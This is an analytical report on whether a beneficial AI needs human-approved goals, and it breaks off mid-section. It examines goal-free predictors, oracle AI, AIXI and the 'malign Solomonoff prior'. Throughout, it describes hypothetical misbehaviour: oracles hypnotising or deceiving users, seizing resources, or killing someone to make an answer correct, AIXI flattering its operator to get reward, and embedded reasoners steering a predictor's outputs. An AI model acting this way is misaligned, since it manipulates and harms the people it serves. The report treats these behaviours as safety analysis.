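# Does a beneficial AI need goals that humans would want it to have? The counterexample of a predictor without goals

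## The claim, the counterexample and what would count as a refutation

Friendly AI is the project of designing an artificial intelligence that benefits people and continues to do so however capable it becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and the early literature on it relies on the idea that a powerful AI will be good for people only if its goals are ones that people would want it to have, which this report calls the matching-goals claim. The claim is hard to dispute for a machine that pursues goals, but the standard counterexample is a machine that has none. It uses a model of the world to turn data into probabilities, and it has no preference about how people use them. If such a machine can exist and do people a great deal of good, then a beneficial AI doesn't need any goals, including ones that people approve of.

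Whether the counterexample works depends on the exact claim and on the meaning of "goal", and both are less clear than they seem. Yudkowsky (2001), in the book-length design study *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI by its results, as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that had "advanced to the point of making real-world plans in pursuit of goals". He added that the term referred to outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, and implied no particular inner design. So the definition requires benefit as well as the absence of harm, and it applies only to machines that already have goals. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, credits Yudkowsky with the term but defines it by the AI's goals, as "AI whose goals are aligned with ours".

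### The argument for friendly goals

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) made the case in seven pages for general readers. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which had published Yudkowsky's study under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Their argument draws on two theses that Bostrom had named and stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

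Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means, because those means help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Tegmark gives the example of a computer-game robot whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot has reason to protect itself, because it can't save any more sheep once it has run into a bomb. It also has reason to collect a potion that would make it faster and a gun that would stop the wolf, though nobody gave it the goal of protecting itself or collecting things.

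With the premises in logical order, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines far more capable than people are possible, and the climb from human level to far above it could be quick, since a machine that is good at designing AI can improve itself.
2. Intelligence doesn't bring good morals with it, because a search for effective plans can serve any goal (orthogonality).
3. Whatever its final goal, such a machine has reason to preserve itself, gain resources and improve itself (instrumental convergence).
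4. Those resources include the ones people live on, and people who object are an obstacle. The machine needn't hate anyone. People are simply "made of atoms it can use for something else".
5. Locking the machine up would pit human intelligence against something better, and other teams would soon build their own.
6. So its final goals have to be ones that people would want.

The essay argues in a different order, starting with the dangerous subgoals and introducing orthogonality only later, as a reply to people who hope that cleverer machines will also be more moral. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine the ancient Greeks coding their own values, including slavery, into the machines. Instead of copying our current values, they suggest an algorithm for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser, which is why the matching-goals claim includes the word "would".

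Boyles and Joaquin (2020) dispute this last part in the published reply, *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*. They offer what they call a more natural but bleaker outlook: if superintelligent machines arise, they won't be that friendly. According to Knowledge (XXG), a Wikipedia mirror and a weak source for this, they are pessimistic because they doubt that machines could reason counterfactually about the values humans would have had. If they are right, step 6 requires something nobody can supply, but this gives no reason to think that the machine must have final goals at all.

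The argument makes that assumption early. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of his premises he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". That description covers machines with cruel goals, odd goals or no goals, but the argument from step 3 onward deals only with machines that have goals. Bostrom states both the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis for agents. His orthogonality thesis describes a graph on which every point is an agent with some level of intelligence and some final goal, so no point represents intelligence without a final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis also leaves out systems without final goals, because it relies on resources being useful for achieving a final goal.

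Definitions of intelligence help to obscure this assumption. Bostrom uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which groups prediction with two skills that do require a goal. The counterexample involves only prediction. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, so a predictor without goals is unintelligent by definition, however much it knows. Rohin Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, found the same assumption throughout the writing on AI risk that he had read when he entered the field. He observed that it was rarely stated and therefore hard to question.

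Muehlhauser and Bostrom end their essay with a list of open technical problems for research, including whether anyone could build an advanced AI that answers questions without the dangerous capacities of a superintelligent agent. If so, the "need" in their title is weaker than it sounds.

### Three readings of the claim

The matching-goals claim can mean at least three things, and a goal-free system bears on only one of them.

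On the *definitional* reading, "Friendly" means "having goals that people would want", which is how Tegmark uses the word. This makes the claim true by definition, so no machine could refute it. A useful predictor without goals would be a good AI that isn't Friendly, and the interesting question would be whether an AI has to be Friendly to be good for us.

On the *agent* reading, the claim is that powerful AIs that pursue goals benefit people only if the goals are ones people would want them to have. Steps 1 to 6 support the claim on this reading. A predictor without goals can't be a counterexample, because the claim covers only AIs that pursue goals. A counterexample would be a powerful agent that benefits people even though its goals are ones nobody would want it to have.

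On the *universal* reading, the claim is that every AI that benefits people has at least one goal that people would want it to have. This is the reading that a single clear case of a beneficial AI without goals would refute.

A weaker version of the claim is that every goal a beneficial AI has must be one people would want. A system with no goals meets that condition trivially, just as someone with no children can truthfully say that all their children are at university. A defender can retreat to this version, which amounts to "no bad goals" and is a sensible thing to ask of an AI. But this gives up the original claim's guidance on what to build, since finding the right goals and putting them into an AI is a different research programme from building one without goals.

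The universal reading also has a trivial refutation. A weather-forecasting program is useful and has no goals in any sense that would worry Muehlhauser and Bostrom, so if it counts as AI, the universal reading has been false for decades. A fair test of the claim would consider AI with broad knowledge of the world, at the level of ability where the Friendly AI writers expected trouble.

Even if a clean refutation there showed that not every beneficial AI needs goals, most of the powerful AIs that people actually build could still have them. Shah argues that nothing about intelligence requires goals, but he also thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely have them by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient.

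### The predictor without goals

The system in the counterexample takes data *x* and returns a probability *Q(y | x)* for some other statement or event *y*. For example, *x* might be a patient's test results and *y* the presence of a disease. The system contains a model of the world, which may include models of people and their plans. It has no goal, meaning no preference for one state of the world over another. It has no actuator, such as a robot arm, bank account or network connection, through which to affect the world. It also gets no reward, so it receives no signal of success or failure after it gives an answer.

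The newest statement of the idea is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, many of them at the research organisation LawZero. The paper distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. A system that only predicts honestly can forecast that someone will lie without lying itself. The paper calls such a system disinterested because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

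Critics have disputed two parts of the description. Discussing the question-answering machine in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky held that thinking itself requires goals. And "no actuator" can't be strictly right, because a forecast affects the world when people read it and act on it. Muehlhauser similarly warned, according to Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, that even an AI that only makes accurate predictions and communicates by text might do harm.

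Assuming for now that the description is accurate, the predictor must still benefit people. A rock has no goals, actuators or reward and is about as safe as anything can be, but nobody thinks rocks refute the matching-goals claim, because the claim is about what benefits people. Yudkowsky's definition required both benefit and no harm from the start. A proposal can easily meet one requirement by giving up the other. For example, cutting enough of a system's channels would make it harmless but also useless, like a rock.

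The benefit also has to come from what the system can do. A rock that happens to block a leaking pipe helps the householder only by luck. A predictor would help people by being right about things they are wrong or ignorant about. Bengio and colleagues list its uses as forecasting, generating hypotheses, scientific work, and checking other AI systems by predicting whether a proposed action would cause harm.

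A defender of the matching-goals claim can reply that predictions benefit no one until someone with decent goals uses them, and that a poisoner can consult the same predictor as a doctor. That's true, and it limits how much benefit anyone should promise from the predictor. But the goals in this reply belong to the user, while the universal reading of the claim requires the AI itself to have them.

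### What "goal" has to mean

People who argue over whether a predictor has goals are often using the word in different senses, and the answer changes with the sense.

One sense of "goal" is the *training objective*, the quantity that training adjusts a system to improve. For a predictor this might be the average of −log *Q(y | x)* over past cases, a penalty that grows as the system gives less probability to what happened. Every trained predictor has a goal in this sense. But a system trained to be accurate need not pursue accuracy. If it did, it would have a reason to make the world easier to predict, rather than just describe it well. Tegmark compares the goals that programmers give an AI with the goal that genes "gave" people. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, but humans invented birth control. A trained predictor may still end up pursuing its score, or something else, but nobody can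 infer its goals from its training objective alone.

Another sense is the *goal that an observer reads into behaviour*. Shah has argued that we learn very little from calling something a "utility maximiser", because any system can be described as one. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a maximiser picks whatever gets the highest expected number. For any system, let *h* be everything that has happened to it so far and *a* its next action. Define *U(h, a)* = 1 if *a* is what the system would in fact do after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less, so the system perfectly maximises *U*. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace, who disagrees with Shah about how much follows from this, gives the example of a creature that just twitches. It too maximises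 a utility function, one that gives the highest value to its own twitching.

Saying that every system has the goal of behaving exactly as it does would be a worthless way to refute the counterexample. It would rule out goal-free systems, but only by giving goals even to rocks, and nobody needs to know whether people would want a rock to have such a goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter standard, under which we ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this standard into a numerical score. In its example, a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. The score measures how much better an observer predicts the mouse by assuming that it is after the cheese, with some degree of competence, than by assuming that it moves at random. A mouse that moves at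 random scores 0. One that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a choice between two options.

They prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect, so by this measure a predictor with no influence on the world would have no goals about it. They also point out that any system without randomness, such as the twitching creature, gets the maximum score with respect to its own outputs. For that reason, they write, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little. We should instead examine the text's later effects.

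The relevant sense of "goal" for the matching-goals claim is a *goal about the world*. A system has such a goal if it has preferences over states of the world and selects its outputs to bring about the ones it prefers. Instrumental convergence needs goals of this kind, because resources and self-preservation help a system only if it is trying to get the world into some state.

### The causal test

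Behaviour alone may not show whether a system has a goal about the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that completely blocks a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their own example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It chooses to go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse goes right. If the cheese is instead on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learns of the change, it goes left. But if its choice no longer affects anything that follows, including where it ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the position of the cheese. So it was adapting because of what its choice would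 bring about.

The further check makes the test useful for predictors. A weather model changes its forecast when air pressure falls, which could be mistaken for the same kind of adaptation, but its outputs depend on the weather and not on the effects of those outputs. If nobody ever heard the forecasts, the model would track the pressure exactly as before. If each forecast of rain sent a whole city indoors, the model would still give the same chance of rain.

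A thermostat is a harder case because it looks like the simplest thing with a goal. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, which now makes the room colder. Because it doesn't adapt to the change, the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore do adapt when taken together, and together they count as an agent.

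The same goes for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that turn out well. Once training is over and the system is frozen, it generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it isn't an agent under the test. The system together with its training does count as one. This is awkward because the frozen system can still do everything its training rewarded. So neither a predictor's outputs nor the process that selected it can depend on the effects of those outputs. A weather office passes if it keeps whichever model best matched past weather. If it keeps whichever model leaves the public happiest, it is selecting for the forecasts' effect on listeners, and it may end up with a model that plays down storms even though nothing inside the model represents the public.

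One of the paper's own examples shows a weakness in the test. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the reward that each action will bring. The critic only predicts, and its score is minus the square of its error. Yet the procedure classes it as an agent, with the score as its goal. Anyone who includes the score among the variables will get the same verdict for other predictors in training, so the test is again treating the training objective as a goal. The verdict has some justification for the critic, because the actor acts on its estimates and so changes the reward that determines its score, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

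Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They observe that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. No amount of watching will cleanly separate the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by some margin. They mainly criticize the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, who had themselves cautioned that a lack of evidence for goals isn't evidence that there are none.

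This is a real difficulty for anyone who hopes to certify that a machine has no goals at all. It is less serious for the counterexample, which depends on comparing a system whose outputs would change if their effects changed with one whose outputs would not. The difficulty also affects the matching-goals claim, because that claim requires a fact about which goals an AI has. A defender who denies on these grounds that any machine is goal-free would therefore have to give up the claim as well as rejecting the counterexample.

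## A question-answering machine with no motives

The simplest candidate for a goal-free AI is a machine that only answers questions. *Neutral AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around 2010, proposes a "neutral" AI with no goals and compares it with Friendly AI and with unfriendly AI, whose goals conflict with ours. The post gives Cyc as an existing example of a neutral AI.

Cyc is a large collection of facts and rules about everyday life that people wrote by hand in a formal language. It does nothing until someone asks it a question, then runs a fixed set of routines and stops, whether or not they have produced an answer. Suppose a system of this kind contains the fact that Rex is a dog and the rule that all dogs are mammals, and someone asks whether Rex is a mammal. The program looks for a rule that would make something a mammal, finds the one about dogs, checks whether Rex is a dog,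 and prints "yes". If someone asks how old Rex is, it finds nothing relevant and stops, without looking for the answer elsewhere.

The author admitted that you could say Cyc has the temporary goal of answering the question. Programmers do use the word this way. In Prolog, a logic programming language, the question is a "goal", and checking whether Rex is a dog is a "subgoal". But these goals are statements to prove, and the program does nothing to make them true. Cyc also fails Kenton and colleagues' test for being an agent, because it would still print "yes" even if doing so caused Rex's owner to sell him.

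### Usefulness and safety

The author asked whether an AI that works like this could be useful, and whether it would be much safer than one with goals.

Many researchers would have doubted that such a machine could be useful. The author named the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on having a body as likely doubters. As counterevidence, the author described SemRep, a program that reads medical papers and can help answer the question "Has anyone said X?" SemRep mostly ignores ordinary grammar. When it finds the phrase "is present in", it looks to the left for a symptom and to the right for a disease. The author also added a search for up to four published statements that together imply X, and considered this a huge advance in capability with little if any extra risk. The search was never used, and it still needed work because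 100,000 abstracts will contain many statements along with their opposites.

The author thought the machine's safety depended on whether we could stop it from using too many resources on a question and from trying to become more intelligent in order to answer it. For example, a machine asked by a physicist whether the Higgs boson exists might use the Earth to build a particle collider. Limiting the resources for each question would help, but a machine that understood economics and human motives might stay within the limit by manipulating people. A commenter added that if the machine were asked how long someone will live, it could ensure its answer was correct by killing that person.

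Cyc can't do any of this because it doesn't make plans. It searches for a chain of statements that leads to the answer, while the machines in these stories search for a chain of actions. The author agreed that many existing designs carry no such risk, but added that "they can't do much", and cared about how much power anyone could get while staying completely safe. So although Cyc is a good example of a system without goals, it doesn't test the matching-goals claim well, because that claim is about far more capable AI.

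### The argument that thinking requires goals

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that AI at that level needs goals, in reply to people who thought that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, wouldn't need any. He said an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data, choose an answer, and improve its own code until it is intelligent enough to answer well. Nearly every way of filling a computer's memory produces no intelligent answers, so a machine that gives brilliant ones must have one of the very few configurations that do. Yudkowsky concluded that it must have the goal of answering questions, which leads to the subgoals of choosing efficient strategies, improving its code and acquiring information.

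He thought people overlook this because answering a question can feel effortless. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything. But to answer, you needed a brain that could understand the question, a well-designed watch, and the skill of turning your head, which you learned as a baby.

The watch is a problem for the argument because it shows that a system can hit a very small target without having goals. Almost no arrangement of metal keeps time, so the watch also hits a very small target, and it tells the time better than its owner could alone. It can do this without trying because the watchmaker already found the right arrangement.

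Yudkowsky could reply that nobody could design a superintelligence the way a watchmaker designs a watch, so the machine would have to do much of the searching itself. That's probably right, but searching doesn't require a goal about the world either, and critics of his argument have used chess programs to make the point. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a chess program that searches many moves ahead as a consequentialist over a narrow domain, meaning that it chooses moves for their expected results. But those results are all positions on a board. The program won't bribe its opponent, however badly it is losing, because it searches only legal moves. A faster computer would only let it look further ahead in the same game.

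Arbital describes how people connect events of different kinds. A good chess move can win a game, winning the game can win a tournament, and the prize money can pay for a rental car to fetch milk. A powerful oracle would have to know about tournaments, money and cars as well as chess. But it would need a goal about the world only if it had to choose among actions that affect those things.

Goals can also get in more subtly. Arbital suggests that if a powerful enough search covers a general enough range of designs, some of the most effective designs it finds may themselves reason about how to get results. Natural selection, for example, produced humans, who plan, without planning anything itself.

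Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in the comments on his post. A commenter called Shane had proposed a passive machine that would absorb data into a huge probability distribution for people to consult, and compared it to GZIP, a file compression program. Compression is closely related to prediction, because a program that guesses the next letter of a text well can store the text in less space. Yudkowsky answered that a machine searching for the best compression program might find one that contained a self-improving AI. Shane replied that the machine would use a much simpler method, which didn't run arbitrary programs. When Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws, Shane guessed that it couldn't, although a different statistical method might approximate their effect. Yudkowsky had shown that Shane's machine, like Cyc, might not be intelligent enough to count as an oracle,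 but he hadn't shown that it would have goals.

### What a machine that directs its own thinking would learn

A harder case is a machine that really does choose its own computations. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider one that learns to imitate people by predicting what they would do. They call Yudkowsky's reasoning the Attention Director Argument, and apply it to this machine roughly as follows:

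1. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think.
2. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to produce an accurate prediction.
3. The best way to achieve most goals is to take complete control over humanity first, if possible, and then use all available resources.
4. The part of the machine that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

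Cohen and Hutter accept, for the sake of argument, that the machine contains an attention director with a goal, but they reject the last two steps. An accurate prediction is a short-term goal, so world domination is a less obvious means to it. Their main objection is that the director would probably never learn that its choices could affect anything outside the calculation.

To choose between thoughts, the director needs a model of what each choice leads to. In a simple model, a choice determines which calculation runs next, and nothing else matters until the prediction comes out. In a more complicated model, the choice changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which can affect other things on Earth. Both models fit everything the director has experienced, because engineers carefully build computers whose calculations don't disturb anything outside them. A director that prefers simple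 explanations will therefore adopt the simple model, in which none of its choices could give it control over anybody. Some unusual calculation might disturb the outside world through a flaw in the hardware, but the director would have no reason to look for it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the complicated model needs an extra component, even if predicting people already requires the machine to know a lot about the Earth, perhaps including the computer it runs on. That knowledge includes only what the computer actually does. To make a choice, the director also needs to know what would follow from every option, including those it will reject. The extra component must therefore connect each possible choice to the state of one particular computer, and it doesn't help to explain anything the director has observed.

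Their argument is persuasive for a sealed machine that works through data it already has, but much weaker for one that can search the web, question its user or order an experiment before it has finished thinking. Such a machine's choices would have visible effects outside the calculation, so the simple model would no longer fit its experience. Yudkowsky's argument still partly holds, because his list of what an intelligent machine has to do included planning what to learn. But it depends on the need to gather information, and a machine can do a great deal of thinking without gathering more.

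### Oracles with the goal of answering

Designers might also deliberately give an oracle the goal of answering well. In the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Oracle AI*, Pablo credits Bostrom with apparently the first proposal for an oracle. In *A Taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (March 2012), Muehlhauser separated oracles that pursue goals from those that are more like very powerful calculators. He argued that making a goal-seeking oracle safe is as hard as building a Friendly AI.

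A goal-seeking oracle chooses its answers to achieve its goal, and those answers affect the world. If its goal is for users to report satisfaction, it could hypnotise them. If its goal is to answer as many questions correctly as possible, it could trick people into asking easy ones, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Designers could add a rule against each of these, but Muehlhauser thought the list of rules would be virtually endless. He concluded that the goal would be safe only if it contained a full specification of human values, and that anyone who could write that specification might as well build a Friendly AI.

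*Dreams of Friendliness* gives a good example of how such a rule can go wrong. Someone proposes that the oracle should treat any effect on the world, apart from its conversations with the programmers, as infinitely bad. But the oracle's spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room, and tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. Everything the oracle could do is therefore infinitely bad, so the rule gives it no way to choose between actions.

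One commenter on Muehlhauser's taxonomy objected that nobody had established its conclusion, and offered a deliberately ridiculous goal: be friendly inside the box, and go wild outside it. This goal is safe for an oracle that can't get out and terrible for an AI at large, so the two don't need the same goals. The example shows that safety depends on the box as well as the goal, though an oracle that has to be "friendly" may still need human values. Muehlhauser also hadn't shown that every combination of a modest goal and a secure box would fail. Another commenter suggested that an oracle might be safe if it could output only a few bits, with no control over their timing, but also gave better reasons for pessimism: nobody knows how few bits would be few enough, and the operators would be tempted to allow more to make the oracle useful.

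Muehlhauser's examples show that simple goals about users or the world can go badly wrong, but they don't show that only a complete account of human values would prevent this. Cohen and Hutter's attention director has a very simple goal. If they are right about what it would learn, that goal would concern only the result of the current calculation, so neither hypnosis nor a simpler world would help achieve it.

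Another objection to oracles without goals is that they don't know what matters to us. Yudkowsky pointed out that any oracle able to supply the code of "an AI that always does the right thing" must be as hard to build as Friendly AI. That's true, but an oracle that couldn't supply this code might still be excellent at working out how proteins fold. Muehlhauser answered this kind of point by arguing that if an oracle can't tell us what we ought to do, many of its answers will be radically unsafe. For example, it might propose a cure for cancer that kills every cell in the body.

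Commenters answered that governments require safety tests for new drugs, and that a goal-free oracle wouldn't be trying to get a dangerous drug past those tests. They compared its mistakes to those of a well-meaning but imperfect scientist. But a scientist who notices that a new protein could destroy the world will probably mention it or decide not to make the protein, while an oracle might leave out the danger because nobody asked. People would have to check the oracle's answers more carefully than a colleague's, and some dangers might be too subtle for them to find.

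None of these machines is a clear counterexample to the matching-goals claim. An oracle with the goal of answering well has a goal that people would want it to have, so it is consistent with the claim even if it is dangerous. Cyc and SemRep have no goals about the world, but they are too limited for a fair test, and they help people only when someone puts them to good use.

The best candidate for a counterexample is a far more capable machine that works through stored data and chooses only what to compute next. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that this machine would have a goal about the world. The argument also applies only to machines with limited computing power, which have to decide which lines of thought to pursue. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, doesn't have to decide because it considers every computable explanation of its data.

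## The ideal sequence predictor

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is the clearest example of a predictor without goals. It treats every prediction problem as guessing the next bit in a string of 0s and 1s, which could encode a novel, a video or a century of weather records. The method starts with every possible computer program, discards those whose output doesn't begin with the data so far, and combines the remaining programs' predictions of the next bit. A program that is *n* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−*n*), so every extra bit halves its weight.

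Suppose only three programs reproduce the data, and they are 3, 5 and 6 bits long. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, a ratio of 8:2:1. If the first two programs print 0 next and the third prints 1, the probability of 0 is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the next bit is 1, the first two programs no longer reproduce the data, and later predictions come from the third alone.

Infinitely many programs really fit any finite string, but the sum works the same way. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the total weight of a string *x* as

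*M(x)* = Σ 2^(−*ℓ(p)*),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and *ℓ(p)* is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next bit is *b* is then *M(xb)* / *M(x)*. In the example, *M(x)* is 11/64 and *M(x0)* is 10/64.

This simple rule predicts very well. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) scores predictors by the usual penalty, −log of the probability they gave to what happened. Over a sequence of any length, the total penalty for Solomonoff's mixture exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight. If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/8, the mixture's total penalty is at most 3 bits higher, even after a trillion predictions. The mixture includes every prediction algorithm that anyone could write. Solomonoff induction therefore avoids the limitations that make Cyc a poor test of the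 matching-goals claim, though it may even be too powerful.

The formula doesn't refer to anything that happens after the prediction. Given the same data, it yields the same probability whether people ignore the forecast or start a war over it, which is how a system without a goal about the world should behave under Kenton and colleagues' test. The formula is a rule for adding up weights. Mathematicians have proved that the rule is accurate, but accuracy isn't a goal it pursues.

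### The same model with a goal added

Marcus Hutter, the co-author of the reply to the Attention Director Argument, turned this predictor into an agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, which includes a numerical reward *r*. Write *h* for the history of actions and observations so far. In the notation that Bill Hibbard uses in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), AIXI predicts with

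*ρ(h)* = Σ 2^(−|*q*|),

where the sum covers every program *q* that would print the observations in *h* if someone fed it the actions in *h*. This is Solomonoff's formula with actions as an extra input. AIXI then works out how good each history is:

*v(h)* = *r(h)* + *γ* max *v(ha)*, taking the best action *a*,

*v(ha)* = Σ *ρ(o | ha)* *v(hao)*, summing over the possible observations *o*.

Here *r(h)* is the latest reward, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Finally, AIXI chooses its action:

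*π(h)* = argmax *v(ha)*, the action with the highest value.

The goal lies in the reward term *r* and the two maximisation steps, "max" and "argmax". Without them, only the predictor remains. Suppose the model gives a 60 per cent chance that the operator will press the reward button after an honest answer, and a 90 per cent chance after flattery. AIXI will flatter the operator unless honesty would lead to more total reward over time. Solomonoff induction would give the same two probabilities, but it has no step that chooses the action with the higher one.

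AIXI's goal concerns only a number that it receives from the world, so it has reason to control whatever part of the world produces that number, including the operator.

A reward doesn't create a goal by itself. If the data include a record of rewards, Solomonoff induction predicts the next one as it would predict rainfall. Maximising something doesn't always create a goal about the world either. Hibbard describes a system that only learns a model of its environment, by choosing the program *q* that maximises *P(h | q)* *ρ(q)*, the probability of the history under that program times the program's prior weight. The system is choosing between explanations of the past, and it only reports the one it chooses. Hibbard states as a proved result that this system will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. He adds that the result may look obvious, but that unintended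 behaviour is subtle enough to make a proof worthwhile.

In 2011 a LessWrong commenter used AIXI and Solomonoff induction to argue against Yudkowsky's view that an oracle needs goals in order to think. AIXI was the only rigorously formulated dangerous AI the commenter knew of, and they said it would manipulate people into rewarding it. They considered its "close cousin", Solomonoff induction, safe because a box that printed Solomonoff's probabilities would not try to control its operator by hiding seizure-inducing patterns in them.

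I think the formulas bear this out for the ideal, with one qualification about what the predictor's programs might contain.

Others in the thread were less sure. One pointed out that a machine able to predict a whole journal issue could also simulate a person well enough to find an argument for letting it out. The machine would have that ability, but its formula has no step that would use it. Another person raised the problem of forecasts that come true because people hear them, and the commenter conceded that a version able to run on a real computer might have this problem.

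### Versions that could run

Nobody can build the ideal predictor, because it is uncomputable. You have to run programs to find out which ones reproduce the data, and some will run forever without printing another bit. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow.

You could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it turns out to fit the data. But the prediction can rise and fall as you do. In the example, if you find the 6-bit program first, the probability that a 0 comes next is zero. It rises to 8/9 when you find the 3-bit program and to 10/11 when you find the 5-bit one. If a very slow 4-bit program then prints the data followed by a 1, the probability falls to 10/15, or about 0.67. Sterkenburg shows that no method can make these estimates approach the answer steadily from below, so you never know how close you are.

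You have to stop computing at some point and give an answer, and any computable rule for when to stop loses the guarantee of good predictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. For any computable predictor, you can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, so some program predicts it perfectly, but the original predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

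A real version therefore has to leave some computations out. A fixed rule can determine which ones, although on Yudkowsky's view choosing what to think about takes a goal. In a LessWrong discussion of Solomonoff induction, one commenter proposed running every program up to some length for up to some number of steps, then taking the vote as usual. This rule doesn't depend on the question or on what people do with the answer. The commenter added that this version keeps a similar guarantee against any rival that fits within the limits. It would still be far too slow to use, since there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text.

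The post that started the 2011 thread proposed a way round this in its recipe for a safe oracle. Someone starts with a mediocre "program predictor", which guesses what a program would print without running it in full. They ask it which program, below a certain length and running time, would make the best program predictor. They then run that program, check its accuracy, and repeat the process. The author suggested using the final predictor to predict the future publications of the Singularity Institute, and reading the complete theory of Friendly AI in them. Used this way, the predictor would need no good goals of its own, but its benefits would depend heavily on the goals of the researchers it was predicting.

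A critic replied that the first predictor would evaluate its successors using its own guesses, so nothing would make them correct its faults. The recipe also raises Yudkowsky's worry that a search for the best compression program might find one that contains an AI with its own goals.

Solomonoff induction has no goals, but calling a real predictor an approximation of it does little to show that the predictor has none. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation if you choose the right programming language and limits, so a machine with goals could qualify too.

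### Reasoners inside the mixture

The ideal itself may not be as clean as it looks. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the programs in the mixture contain reasoners with goals of their own, who could bias its predictions. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a clearer version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The mixture includes short programs that simulate whole universes with simple laws. Such a program might take unimaginably long to run, but only its length counts against it.
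2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals evolve and spread.
3. To take part in the vote, the program also needs a rule for reading bits out of its universe, such as reporting the state of one location at regular intervals.
4. The beings discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe has some weight in predictors of this kind. They guess which reading rules are simple enough to matter, and take control of the locations those rules would read.
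5. They simulate other universes, find someone who is using such a predictor to make an important decision, and send out the same data that this person has seen. Their program now fits the data, so it keeps its vote.
6. When the decision comes, they send whatever bits will get the person to do what they want.

Xu illustrates the fourth step with a program that simulates our own universe and, from the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control what the program prints by moving iron around. The program is too long to have much weight, but beings in a simpler universe might find a better way to influence the predictor. In the last step, someone might ask the predictor which program to write and run next, and the beings could answer with a program that serves their values, or even one that runs the beings themselves.

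If the reasoners' program had most of the weight, the predictor's output would depend on what the reasoners wanted to happen, even though nobody gave the predictor a goal and its formula is still just a sum. If they learned from the data that a prediction would now have the opposite effect, they would send different bits. By the causal test, the mixture would then behave like an agent, with goals that no human had chosen or would want it to have.

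### How much weight they would have

The argument depends on whether the reasoners' program can compete with honest programs on length. An honest program might specify the laws of our universe and then pick out the particular camera or keyboard that the data come from, which takes many bits. The reasoners' program has to specify their universe and a rule for reading its output, but not which camera or keyboard to predict, because the reasoners work that out.

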